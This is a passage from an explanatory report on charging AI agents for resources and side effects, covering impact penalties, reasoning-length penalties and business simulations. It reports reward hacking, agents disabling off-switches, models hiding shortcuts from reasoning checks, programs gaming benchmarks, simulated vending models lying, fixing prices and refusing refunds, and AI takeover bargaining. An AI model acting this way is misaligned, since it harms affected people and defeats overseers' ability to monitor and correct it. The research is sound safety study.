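The proposed remedy is a more cautious base distribution. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of human behaviour that remains plausible. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this distribution is guaranteed to stay at least as close to actual human behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to compute the distribution efficiently. An agent that stays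 close to it may also lose some of its potential to outperform people at the task.

### Measuring the departure differently

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, change what the agent is penalised for. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some base policy (a way of behaving, such as ordinary human driving) encounters. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy would. In their traffic simulation, higher average speeds usually mean shorter journeys. But when the simulated self-driving cars maximise average speed, they block the slip roads, so motorway traffic flows freely while everyone behind the blockage waits indefinitely.

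Laidlaw and colleagues measure departures by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, the average of p/p₀ − 1 over what the agent does, and use its square root as the charge. χ² rises much faster than KL for very unlikely behaviour. Making the one-in-a-million exploit 99% likely gives a KL divergence of about 14 nats, but the square root of χ² is about 990. With a weight of 1 on that charge, the agent has no reason to use an exploit worth 20.

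They apply the charge to the situations the agent gets into as well as to its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. This is a milder form of the share-trading problem, since many small departures add up to a large one.

With this charge, Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and improvements are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

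true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r

With r at 0.8 and χ² at 1, a proxy improvement of 1 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.5. A proxy improvement of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any true improvement, because the lower limit is then below zero. The formula applies only to agents that stay within the situations the base policy also enters.

The next table gives the true reward they measured on five tasks, where higher is better (traffic and diabetes are in thousands).

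| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no charge | KL charge on actions | χ² charge on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy on every task. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage but brought little or no improvement over the base policy on the pandemic and diabetes tasks, whereas the χ² penalty improved on the base policy on every task. Laidlaw and colleagues got these results by using the true reward to choose the best penalty weight for each method, which designers can't do if they only have a proxy.

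In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that agents trained by this method still sometimes entered situations the base policy never enters. The method uses a second neural network to estimate how unusual a situation is, and Laidlaw and colleagues had not trained that network enough, so the penalty was too low. More training reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues also trained agents to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation, which made them more reliable when the true reward differed from the proxy in unexpected ways. On two tasks their estimator detected no unfamiliar situations, but they warn that it may have missed rare ones.

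A penalty on KL divergence from the original model may also fail to separate cheating from honest progress. In the loophole experiments of Wang and colleagues, the KL divergence of the cheating and honest models rose in much the same way during training. Both had learned to do something the original model didn't do, and the penalty would have discouraged both.

Developers can reduce this problem if they have some information about the true reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a few true-reward measurements to adjust how strongly a model follows its proxy. Other methods improve the proxy itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists more detailed reward signals and evaluators that change as the model does, alongside limits on the model's drift. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a KL penalty helped a great deal when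 a language model trained on an ordinary reward model. After further training made the reward model's scores more pessimistic, the language model did better without the penalty.

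## Can the cost term include what the agent takes from others?

An agent with the right goal can do harm while using few resources itself, because other people may bear most of the cost. Suppose the agent needs paint for the car. It can buy a tin, which costs it 0.3 in money and effort, or take one from a neighbour's shed, which costs it 0.05. The theft also costs the neighbour 0.4 in lost paint and trouble. If a pink car is worth 1, the plans score as follows:

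| Weight on the agent's own costs | Weight on the neighbour's loss | Buy the paint | Take the paint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the designers charge the agent only for its own costs, it steals the paint instead of buying it, and doubling the charge doubles the advantage of stealing. Counting the neighbour's loss makes buying the better plan, but doubling λ, the weight on the agent's own costs, makes stealing better again. The designers would have to raise the charge for other people's losses whenever they raised λ.

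Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an *externality*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that misreads a web page and places a bad order, which affects a seller, a rival firm and perhaps the safety of workers. A clerk who misread the page would place one bad order, but the agent may place forty before anyone looks. The usual remedies are regulation beforehand and liability afterwards. Liability depends on tracing the harm, which is difficult when the web page, the model and the people who authorised the agent all contributed to it.

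Current AI agents sometimes take unauthorised actions while completing their tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks containing traps, such as an ambiguous request or an easily confused recipient. The models took unauthorised actions in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4% for the other traps. The models may have misunderstood more often than they cut corners, but a score that counts only finished tasks leaves out the harm in both cases.

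### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes charging an AI both for the resources it uses and for its effects outside the task. He pictures advanced AI as a collection of services that each do a particular job, instead of a single agent with goals of its own. Drexler argues that stronger optimisation can make an AI safer, contrary to a common assumption, if the task is also limited in space, time and scope.

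Drexler argues from ordinary engineering that optimising a machine for one job rules out others. A racing car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. Abilities that a task doesn't need use up resources, so developers who charge for resources will end up with systems that lack those abilities. Drexler's example is an efficient translation system that can't plan a route. General-purpose language models have weakened this part of the case since 2019, because a single network can now do both.

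If an AI's task is limited so that it gets credit only for what happens in one workshop this week, it has no reason to change anything on another continent or next year. It could still do so by accident, or damage something in the workshop. An AI that loses points for such effects has a reason to look for plans without them, and the better it is at optimising, the more of them it will avoid.

Drexler would also have developers charge a system for computation while they build it, at a price chosen "to shape the system under development" even if real computing costs are lower. A system with little spare capacity for planning outside its task would struggle to work out a perverse plan, including one nobody had thought to forbid. The drawback is that a charge for computation can also remove safety checks, as the careful and crude ways of painting a car show.

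Drexler addresses the worry that this much optimisation is itself dangerous. He argues that designing a system for a given task, with given machines and a short deadline, is also a bounded task and needn't involve acting on the wider world. He suggests using some of the optimising power to measure side effects. Developers could train models on large collections of human opinions to predict what people would care about and approve of, then use the predictions to flag problems and restrict other systems.

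In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares such services to a human organisation. AI systems propose and criticise plans, people choose among them, and other systems carry out parts of the chosen plan within fixed budgets. On this view, optimising such a task means using as few resources as possible. Drexler grants that an AI that persistently pursued an unlimited goal would tend to seek resources and protect itself. But he argues that unlimited goals are a design choice, and that developers can build highly capable systems without them.

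The AI in this argument is safe mostly because of the conditions the argument assumes. An AI with a small, short task and a charge for everything it does to people would be fairly safe almost by definition. If the charge leaves something out, stronger optimisation makes the AI better at exploiting the omission. Even the claim that optimising means using less depends on how designers define success. An AI that must be 95% sure the car is pink, at the lowest cost, will use as little as it can, while one rewarded for each further gain in certainty will keep using resources until the charge for more outweighs the reward.

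A service that has to finish on time and within budget also has a reason to shift its costs onto others. The safeguard is to charge it for its effects on people, but if that charge relies on a model of human approval, an optimiser can exploit the model's errors, as it can with reward models in RLHF. People may also give AIs unbounded tasks. Drexler expects that bad actors could set an AI to make as much money as possible online, and ordinary businesses also have reasons to tell an agent to maximise profit.

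### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much damage an omission from an AI's objective can do. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility is continuous and increases with each attribute. The robot's proxy is also continuous and increasing, but it depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The attributes compete for shared resources because a continuous function that increases with every attribute must stay within a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually, stays within the limit, and eventually maximises the proxy.

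Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes, so the state wouldn't be final.

That may be harmless if the lowest values are tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the result is arbitrarily bad. Suppose that for every level of utility u, the feasible states in which people have at least u form a *compact* set, one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse than u. Then for every u, every such proxy and every missing attribute, there is a number B such that if the attribute's lowest possible value is below B, people's utility ends up at u or less once the proxy converges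 to its upper limit. (If the proxy only keeps coming back towards that limit, utility keeps falling to u or arbitrarily close to it.) Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, the guarantee of harm fails for at least one proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. People's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of the squares of these four attributes can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

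| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

People gain at first, because giving up a little diversity frees enough resources to raise revenue a lot, but they end up worse off than when they started.

The theorems assume that the robot continues until the proxy can't rise any more, so they don't apply to a robot that stops earlier because of a charge for resources. Such a charge might stop this robot near the best mix, with 5 of everything, but only by luck, because neither the proxy nor a charge for the robot's own effort depends on diversity or well-being.

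Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that must leave every attribute missing from its proxy unchanged. If the proxy matches people's utility while those attributes stay fixed, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In their example, though, this robot can't do anything useful, because all the resources are in use at the start and raising revenue would mean reducing diversity or well-being. A rule against taking anything from others would also forbid the exchanges that make everyone better off.

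Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by letting people update the proxy frequently. At each step, the proxy includes the attributes people currently value most and least per unit of resources, and the robot keeps the rest constant. If utility is concave, the resource limit is convex, and both are smooth enough, this process converges to the best possible state. In the example, the robot would exchange diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement until it had 5 of each. They admit that keeping a large and unknown set of attributes constant is difficult in practice.

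### A price on lost options

Designers who can't list everything people value could instead charge an agent for lost options. An agent that breaks a vase or damages a machine, for example, can no longer achieve goals that depend on it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which charges an agent whenever an action changes its ability to achieve other goals.

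The designers give the agent its main reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The size of this number depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so the designers divide it by the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing:

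SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could achieve 10 on each after doing nothing. If an action lowers one to 7 and raises the other to 12, the penalty is the total change, 3 + 2 = 5, and the scale is the total after doing nothing, 20. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 × 5/20, or about 0.17. If an action ends the agent's activity, all its auxiliary values fall to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent loses λ. In tests where reaching the target ended the game and earned 1, no agent with λ above 1 reached it.

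AUP also penalises an agent for becoming better at achieving other goals. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing afterwards, so avoiding shutdown greatly increases what it can do. If AUP penalised only losses of ability, it would not penalise the agent for avoiding shutdown. Because it penalises gains too, it also discourages the agent from acquiring power, which a charge for resources may miss if gaining the power takes few resources.

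The designers also have to decide what to compare an action with. If they use the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and has a reason to prevent them. If they use the state the world would have reached had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back on the belt afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, so leaving the vase alone after saving it adds no further penalty.

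This comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. Disabling it immediately looks only one point better than waiting, because the agent could still disable it on the next step. But with the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the difference between disabling the switch and being shut down is about 250 points. To catch delayed effects, they have the agent predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compare that with doing nothing throughout.

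The method was tested in five small grid worlds, and the full version reached the best outcome in all of them. A version that measured change from the starting state blocked a pallet on its way to a person. Another, which measured change from what would have happened without the agent, took a vase off a conveyor belt and then put it back. A version that charged only for losses disabled its off-switch. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Each world had at most dozens of states and one side effect to avoid.

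### The SafeLife experiments

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* and wrote that impact measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. SafeLife uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid and creates or destroys cells. Small disturbances can spread unpredictably, so the agent can do a lot of damage without detecting it.

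In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. Agents earned rewards for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The rewards did not depend on the green cells, which the researchers used to measure side effects. They compared the final green cells with those that would have been there had the agent done nothing.

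Their agent had only one auxiliary goal, which nobody designed by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while Turner and colleagues collected images of the grid. They trained a network to compress each image into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could achieve from different positions. After that, it trained on its task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. They usually repeated this for four sets of eight environments, with five training runs for each set. The table compares the results with those from the same learning method without a penalty.

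| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build grey cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

A simpler charge applied to every cell that differed from its starting state. The agent trained with this charge earned less reward than the AUP agent on every task, although it had fewer side effects on two of the three tasks without random yellow cells. When yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned no reward. Another version of AUP used a random formula for its auxiliary goal instead of the compressed images. It did well only on the task with yellow cells, so the choice of goal made some difference.

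The penalty weight λ also affected behaviour. On the easiest building task, the agent was more cautious when λ was 0.5 than when it was 0.1, and at higher values it stopped moving entirely. It did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They tested agents in the same environments used for training, and note that an agent can still cause expensive damage while it is learning.

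### Whose options?

AUP measures the agent's own options, which may differ from other people's. If the agent could already take the neighbour's paint whenever it liked, moving the tin to its own workshop barely changes its options. AUP doesn't penalise the agent for leaving the neighbour unable to paint the fence.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a better reason for pricing options, and a warning. They consider an agent that doesn't know its true goal until people reveal it at some later time. If the probability of this is p at each step, the best thing to do until then is to maximise

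(1 − p) × (expected reward now) + p × (expected value of pursuing the true goal from here)

with later steps discounted a little more than usual. The agent therefore accepts less reward now in exchange for being able to pursue a wide range of possible goals. This supports charging for lost options, but it also gives the agent a reason to gain new ones, which the 2019 penalty discourages. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent trying to keep its own options open might prevent people from correcting it.

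Overseers could judge the effects on others directly. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, and penalise the agent when an action's scores differ from those of a safe default action. They also adjust λ as the agent works, raising it after each harmful action and lowering it slightly after each harmless one. With a target harm rate of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions undo the increase from one harmful action. In a text adventure with a target of 10%, five overseers based on a smaller model cut the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49.

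Like the adjustable penalty for training neural networks, this price rises only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed the harm. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. Harm may also be hard to notice. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested AI judges on records of agents using computers. GPT-5.5, the best judge at recognising side effects, correctly labelled 24.1% of them, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. Some judges may have noticed the harm and put it in the wrong category, but a charge for side effects would require the correct category.

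Most researchers don't train language-model agents with a charge for what the agents take from others. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating finished agents, and some have built separate programs that block hard-to-reverse actions.

### Trying too hard to change nothing

An agent can also cause trouble by working too hard to reduce its impact. Arbital gives the example of an AI that paints one car pink while trying to bring all its other effects as close to zero as possible. Arbital warns that the AI might search through strange plans to improve the twentieth decimal place of its impact score, and this search could find and exploit any subtle flaw in the measure. Putting the rescued vase back on the belt and building a second robot to avoid a penalty both exploit flaws of this kind. Arbital favours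 an agent that gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to lower it, which requires mild optimisation as well as a penalty for impact.

A charge for effort could provide some of this mildness. Suppose painting the car does 0.1 of harm to others, and each round of care halves the remaining harm but adds 0.001 to the agent's effort charge. The agent stops after six rounds, leaving about 0.0016 of harm. Without the charge, it would never stop. If the charge were ten times as large, it would stop after three rounds and leave eight times as much harm.

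## What happens when trained AI systems are charged for what they use?

Developers of language models already put a price on effort, mostly to save money. A *reasoning model* writes out its working before it answers, and the working can run to tens of thousands of tokens, many of which do nothing for the answer. Several teams have therefore trained such models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that score well, using a score that falls as the answer gets longer. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) writes this score as

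Acc(L) − λL

where L is the length of the answer and Acc(L) is the accuracy the model reaches at that length. This is U − λC, with accuracy as the goal and tokens as the cost.

### Paying by the token

At the best length, accuracy rises with length at a rate of exactly λ. Because accuracy is still rising, *Not All Tokens Matter* concludes that a fixed penalty per token makes the model stop too early. The effect is greatest on hard questions. As an illustration, suppose the chance of a right answer after L thousand tokens is 1 − e^(−kL), the same curve as in the pink car example, with k = 1 for an easy question and k = 0.1 for a hard one.

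| Price per thousand tokens | Easy question: tokens | Easy question: accuracy | Hard question: tokens | Hard question: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6,900 | 99.9% | 46,000 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 4,600 | 99% | 23,000 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 3,000 | 95% | 6,900 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2,300 | 90% | 0 | 0% |

At a price of 0.1, the model gets one easy question in ten wrong and doesn't attempt the hard ones.

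Researchers have tried many ways around this. The Adaptive Length Penalty, covered in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), has the model attempt each question several times and sets a higher price for questions it usually gets right. In the illustration, a price of 0.05 for the easy question and 0.005 for the hard one would give 95% accuracy on both, using 3,000 and 30,000 tokens respectively. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) proposes a penalty that is more lenient on long answers. Other methods, surveyed in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), adjust the price during training as accuracy changes, or apply it only where it is unlikely to do harm. *Not All Tokens Matter* starts with a negative λ, which rewards longer answers until the model's accuracy levels off.

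These changes make sense for getting correct answers, but they remove part of what made the cost term attractive for safety. Kinniment's puzzle-solving agent was supposed to give up when the puzzles became too hard. An agent with an open-ended goal stops if the charge rises with use. Here the charge eases as the question gets harder or the answer gets longer, so the model can use the most resources on the jobs that need them most. Yudkowsky and Soares expected companies to avoid training AI to give up on difficult problems, and this research fits their prediction.

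Real models often lose less accuracy than the table suggests. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) used about the simplest length penalty, cutting off any answer that ran past a limit. With better training techniques, it shortened answers by more than 70% and still beat the accuracy of all previous baselines. *DLER* attributes earlier losses of accuracy to poor training rather than crude penalties. If a model can drop that much text without getting worse, most of the text was presumably padding, and accuracy had stopped rising long before the answer ended.

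The NVIDIA researchers also used the savings to have their model write several short answers in parallel, which gave it 28% higher accuracy than DeepSeek-R1-7B with a shorter wait. This looks like the rebound that environmental economists describe, although here it was the developers who decided to use the savings.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares a cap on answer length with the same cap plus a price, using small models that solve maths problems. The cap alone, which cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, made them shorter, and accuracy generally stayed the same or improved. Adding a price, in the form of a length penalty with a weight of 0.1, shortened the answers further while preserving accuracy. A cap and a price can therefore work together, and they might do so for steel or energy too.

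A harsh penalty for overrunning can teach a model to guess. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a correct answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an overlong answer −1, before a further adjustment for length. Suppose a model could work carefully, with a 60% chance of finishing correctly and a 40% chance of running over the limit, or guess immediately, with a 25% chance of being right. Careful work would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and guessing would score 0.25. If overrunning scored 0, careful work would average 0.6. With the penalty, the model would learn to guess unless it learned to watch its length and stop before the limit.

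In all these experiments, the developers apply the formula during training. The finished model may only have learned to be brief, without any goal of saving tokens or finding ways to get them at a lower charge. It also can't buy or build anything while it answers a maths question. The results are therefore good evidence that a charge can reduce searching, but very little evidence about whether it would keep an agent from acquiring resources.

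### What gets left out

A charge for length penalises useful reasoning as well as padding. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, ordinary length penalties can punish essential steps in a long, correct answer and reward redundant text in a short one. The essential steps often occur where the model had several plausible ways to continue. One remedy, DeCS, finds the shortest opening part of the reasoning that is enough to reach the right answer and penalises only the text after it.

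The penalty could also make a model's reasoning less honest. The accuracy reward in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a model that finds the answer through a loophole gets the full reward. A per-token penalty favours quick loopholes like those that Wang and colleagues planted, and it also favours leaving them unmentioned. With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, a hundred tokens explaining the loophole would lower the model's score by 0.001 and add nothing to its accuracy. These experiments usually measure accuracy and length, neither of which shows whether models trained this way hide more shortcuts.

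In a training run at Google, a penalty was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The developers had meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, not for using resources. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that words and phrases to do with cheating became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

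According to Google's longer safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same run. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the amount of talk about cheating stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence, though this result comes from one small experiment that was not part of any finished product.

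Pressure on AI-written programs to save time is a closer parallel to a resource charge. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models (Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) speed up programs for graphics chips on 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. Each new version that a model proposed replaced the current one if it did better. Gallego then tested the winning programs on settings that had not been used to select them.

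Of 53 improvements, 16 did not carry over. Some of the winning programs checked which settings they were running with and used highly tuned code on those the benchmark timed. On other settings, they were slow or silently gave wrong results. Nobody had asked the models to cheat, and Gallego classes some of the 16 failures as ordinary overfitting or as harmless. But where a program detected the benchmark's settings, the charge for time had reduced the measured time without making the program faster in general use.

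This process shows that a cost term can favour programs whose measured cost is misleadingly low, even when no agent intends to mislead. It selected programs without retraining the models that wrote them, so it doesn't show that any model had acquired a goal of saving time. Gallego recommends measuring how fast programs run on hidden settings, as well as whether they are correct, and choosing settings that a program can't list in advance.

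### A year in the vending business

Reasoning models are charged for their thinking but have little chance to do anything else. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems run businesses, has the opposite arrangement. A language model has $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as possible from a vending machine in San Francisco. The model finds suppliers on the internet, haggles by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. It also has to deal with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

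Under the instructions, only the model's final bank balance counts. Its goal is therefore income minus expenses, both in dollars, with no upper limit, although this goal comes from a prompt and not from training. The model also pays a small charge for time, $2 a day for the machine's location. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 and made about $41 a day after expenses, so the daily fee gave it no reason to stop.

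In Andon Labs' report *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), several of the models increased their profit at other people's expense. The balances below are averages from runs in which each model worked alone, but some of the conduct occurred in the Arena, a version in which several models run competing vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
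|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods nobody had charged it for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

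Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number on purpose. In one case, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested and failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price. The lie took one email and could save the model 35 cents on every can. The model's accounts leave out the supplier's loss, as in the example of the paint in the neighbour's shed.

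Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 also colluded on prices when they ran competing vending machines. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. The model also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer to control its supplies. This was a modest form of resource acquisition, and the model planned it even though its goal was to maximise profit after expenses.

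The link between misconduct and profit is weak in these results. The most profitable model never lied. Opus 5.5 did not collude as Opus 5 had, and it also made less money, but the balances come from solo runs, in which there was no one to collude with. Training had presumably given all the models some concern for honesty, and they differed in how much of it remained when they were told to care only about money. The tests also don't isolate the effect of the cost term, since every model paid its expenses. They show that serious misconduct can occur even when models pay their expenses, but not that paying expenses causes it.

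The models didn't pay for their own computation. A simulated year cost Andon Labs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Suppose someone choosing between the two subtracted this cost from the profit, at various prices:

| Weight on computing costs | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15,515 | $14,428 |
| 1 | $14,705 | $14,324 |
| 2 | $13,895 | $14,220 |

The choice switches from the model that never lied to the one that did when computation is charged at twice its actual price. Two models are far too few to suggest that honesty generally takes more computation, but a higher charge for thinking can favour the worse-behaved option, as it did with the crude way of painting the car. Harmful acts can also be cheap. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off and no defenders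 to stop it, broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network at a median cost of $168.

Limiting how much a model thinks would sometimes improve its results. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on its "High" effort setting than on "Max", where it used about five times as many reasoning tokens. The company suspects that the extra thinking filled up the model's working memory, which it then had to condense more than twice as often, losing information each time. If so, the extra thinking was already reducing its profit, but the model didn't take enough account of this, whereas an ideal maximiser would have thought less even without a charge.

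### Do language models recognise enough?

Vending-Bench never tells a model that it has earned enough, so it can't show whether a model would stop at a target. *BioBlue* (Roland Pihlakas and co-authors, 2025) tests this more directly, using simple, text-based simulations for language models. Some of the tasks involve *homeostasis*, keeping a quantity near a target, as the body does with its temperature, where too much is as bad as too little. In others, the model has several goals with diminishing returns, so it does better by pursuing all of them than by putting everything into one.

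In both tasks, a maximiser that understood its score would behave moderately even without a charge for resources. Suppose a model scores −(x − 20)², where x is the amount of food it has stored. It scores 0 at 20 units and −1 at 21, so a maximiser stops at 20. Or suppose it divides 100 units of effort between two goals, and its score is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. An even split scores about 14.1, while putting everything into one goal scores only 10.

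The language models in *BioBlue* often kept to the target at first. But in some long runs they later ignored it and pushed a quantity up without limit, or pursued one goal and neglected the others. After that, they usually didn't recover. Other runs finished without these failures. Pihlakas and co-authors argue that the models understood the tasks and hadn't merely become confused, because the failures resembled runaway maximisation more than random mistakes.

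A model that has written "collect more" many times in a row may simply be continuing the pattern rather than acting on a drive to maximise, and the two would look the same from outside. The difference matters less to someone who has to rely on the model, because a charge for resources written into its instructions could fail in the same way as the target did. An ideal cost-sensitive maximiser applies U − λC at every step, but a language model that has lost track of the target in its instructions might well lose track of λ too.

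The models in *BioBlue* were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Andon Labs finds that the best models now stay steadily active throughout the simulated year, with no sign of getting worse, so newer models may keep to a target for longer. But a model that drifted into maximising money would not score worse on Vending-Bench, because its instructions are to maximise money.

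## Would it be better to limit the goal than to charge for the means?

An agent that is charged for steel still has the goal of getting as many pink cars as possible, and once steel becomes cheap enough, the price no longer limits it. Designers could instead change the goal itself, so that getting as many cars as possible is worth hardly more to the agent than getting a modest number.

### An AI that settles for $394

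In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend training AIs to be *risk-averse in resources*, so that each extra dollar or hour of computing is worth less to the AI than the one before. For an AI with w dollars, they propose the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

This has the same shape as the one-car agent's chance of success. Utility starts at 0 and gets ever closer to 1, and α determines how quickly. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), because the agent accepts the same bets however rich it is. With α at 0.01, the value Thornley and MacAskill mostly use, the AI values a coin toss for $100 at about $38, so it prefers a certain $40.

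Suppose this AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and will have nothing if it fails. Its utility can't exceed 1 however much the universe contains, so an attempt is worth at most 0.5. People offer it x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word. Cooperating is then worth

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

which rises above 0.5 once x reaches $394. Paid as a wage, that is about ten cents a day. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want 98% of the universe for the same deal.

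If p is the chance that people pay and q the chance that a takeover succeeds, the offer has to be more than

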